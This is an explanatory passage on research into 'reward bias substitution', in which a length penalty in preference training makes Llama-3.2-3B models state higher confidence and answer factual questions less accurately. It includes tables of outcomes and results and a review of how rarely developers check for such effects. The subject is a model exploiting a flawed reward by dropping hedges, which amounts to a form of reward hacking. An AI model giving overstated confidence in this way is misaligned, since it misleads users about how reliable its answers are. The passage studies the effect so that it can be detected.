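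### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can work as intended and still leave the trained model no better. Lamparth and colleagues call one such outcome reward bias substitution. In the kind of training they analyse, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), with all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. The constant β controls how far the model can move from its original probabilities.

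Suppose a model is equally likely to give a careful 300-word answer with hedges or a confident 100-word one. If the careful answer gets a reward of 5 and the confident one gets 4, training with β = 1 raises the probability of the careful answer to 73%. A developer who wants shorter answers then subtracts 1 point per 100 words. The rewards become 2 and 3, and the probability of the confident answer after training rises from 27% to 73%. The penalty depends only on length, but it makes the model more confident because the confident answer was shorter.

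The researchers classify a correction's results by whether the trained model's answers actually improved and whether any other unwanted feature changed.

| Real quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | successful correction | success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | no useful effect | neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

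A proof shows that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and changes only the language model to be trained. The score stays the same, but the outcome of training differs. Testers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the answers that models produce after training with and without the correction.

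To test whether substitution happens in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and trained four models at each setting. They measured the models' accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
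|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. At the higher setting, it also made the models more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

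The gap between confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase and higher confidence for only four, so the result is stronger evidence of harm to factual accuracy than of a large shift toward confident answers. The researchers suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score low, but they didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence during training. The models also reported their confidence as a number, and a model can give a high number without sounding assertive. The experiment used one language model and one reward model, and the four models at the higher setting varied widely in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. There was no clear change in sycophancy.

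The same team retested two published corrections for length bias by having reward models choose the best of many answers to each prompt. One correction had reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. But training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. The quality of the chosen answers fell for two of the five reward models. The method by Fein and colleagues improved quality for four of the five, although several of the same researchers worked on both papers.

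A developer who removes a bonus for warmth should therefore train a model with the corrected reward and check its answers for changes in accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. Few developers do this. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training, and none had measured whether the resulting models became more confident.
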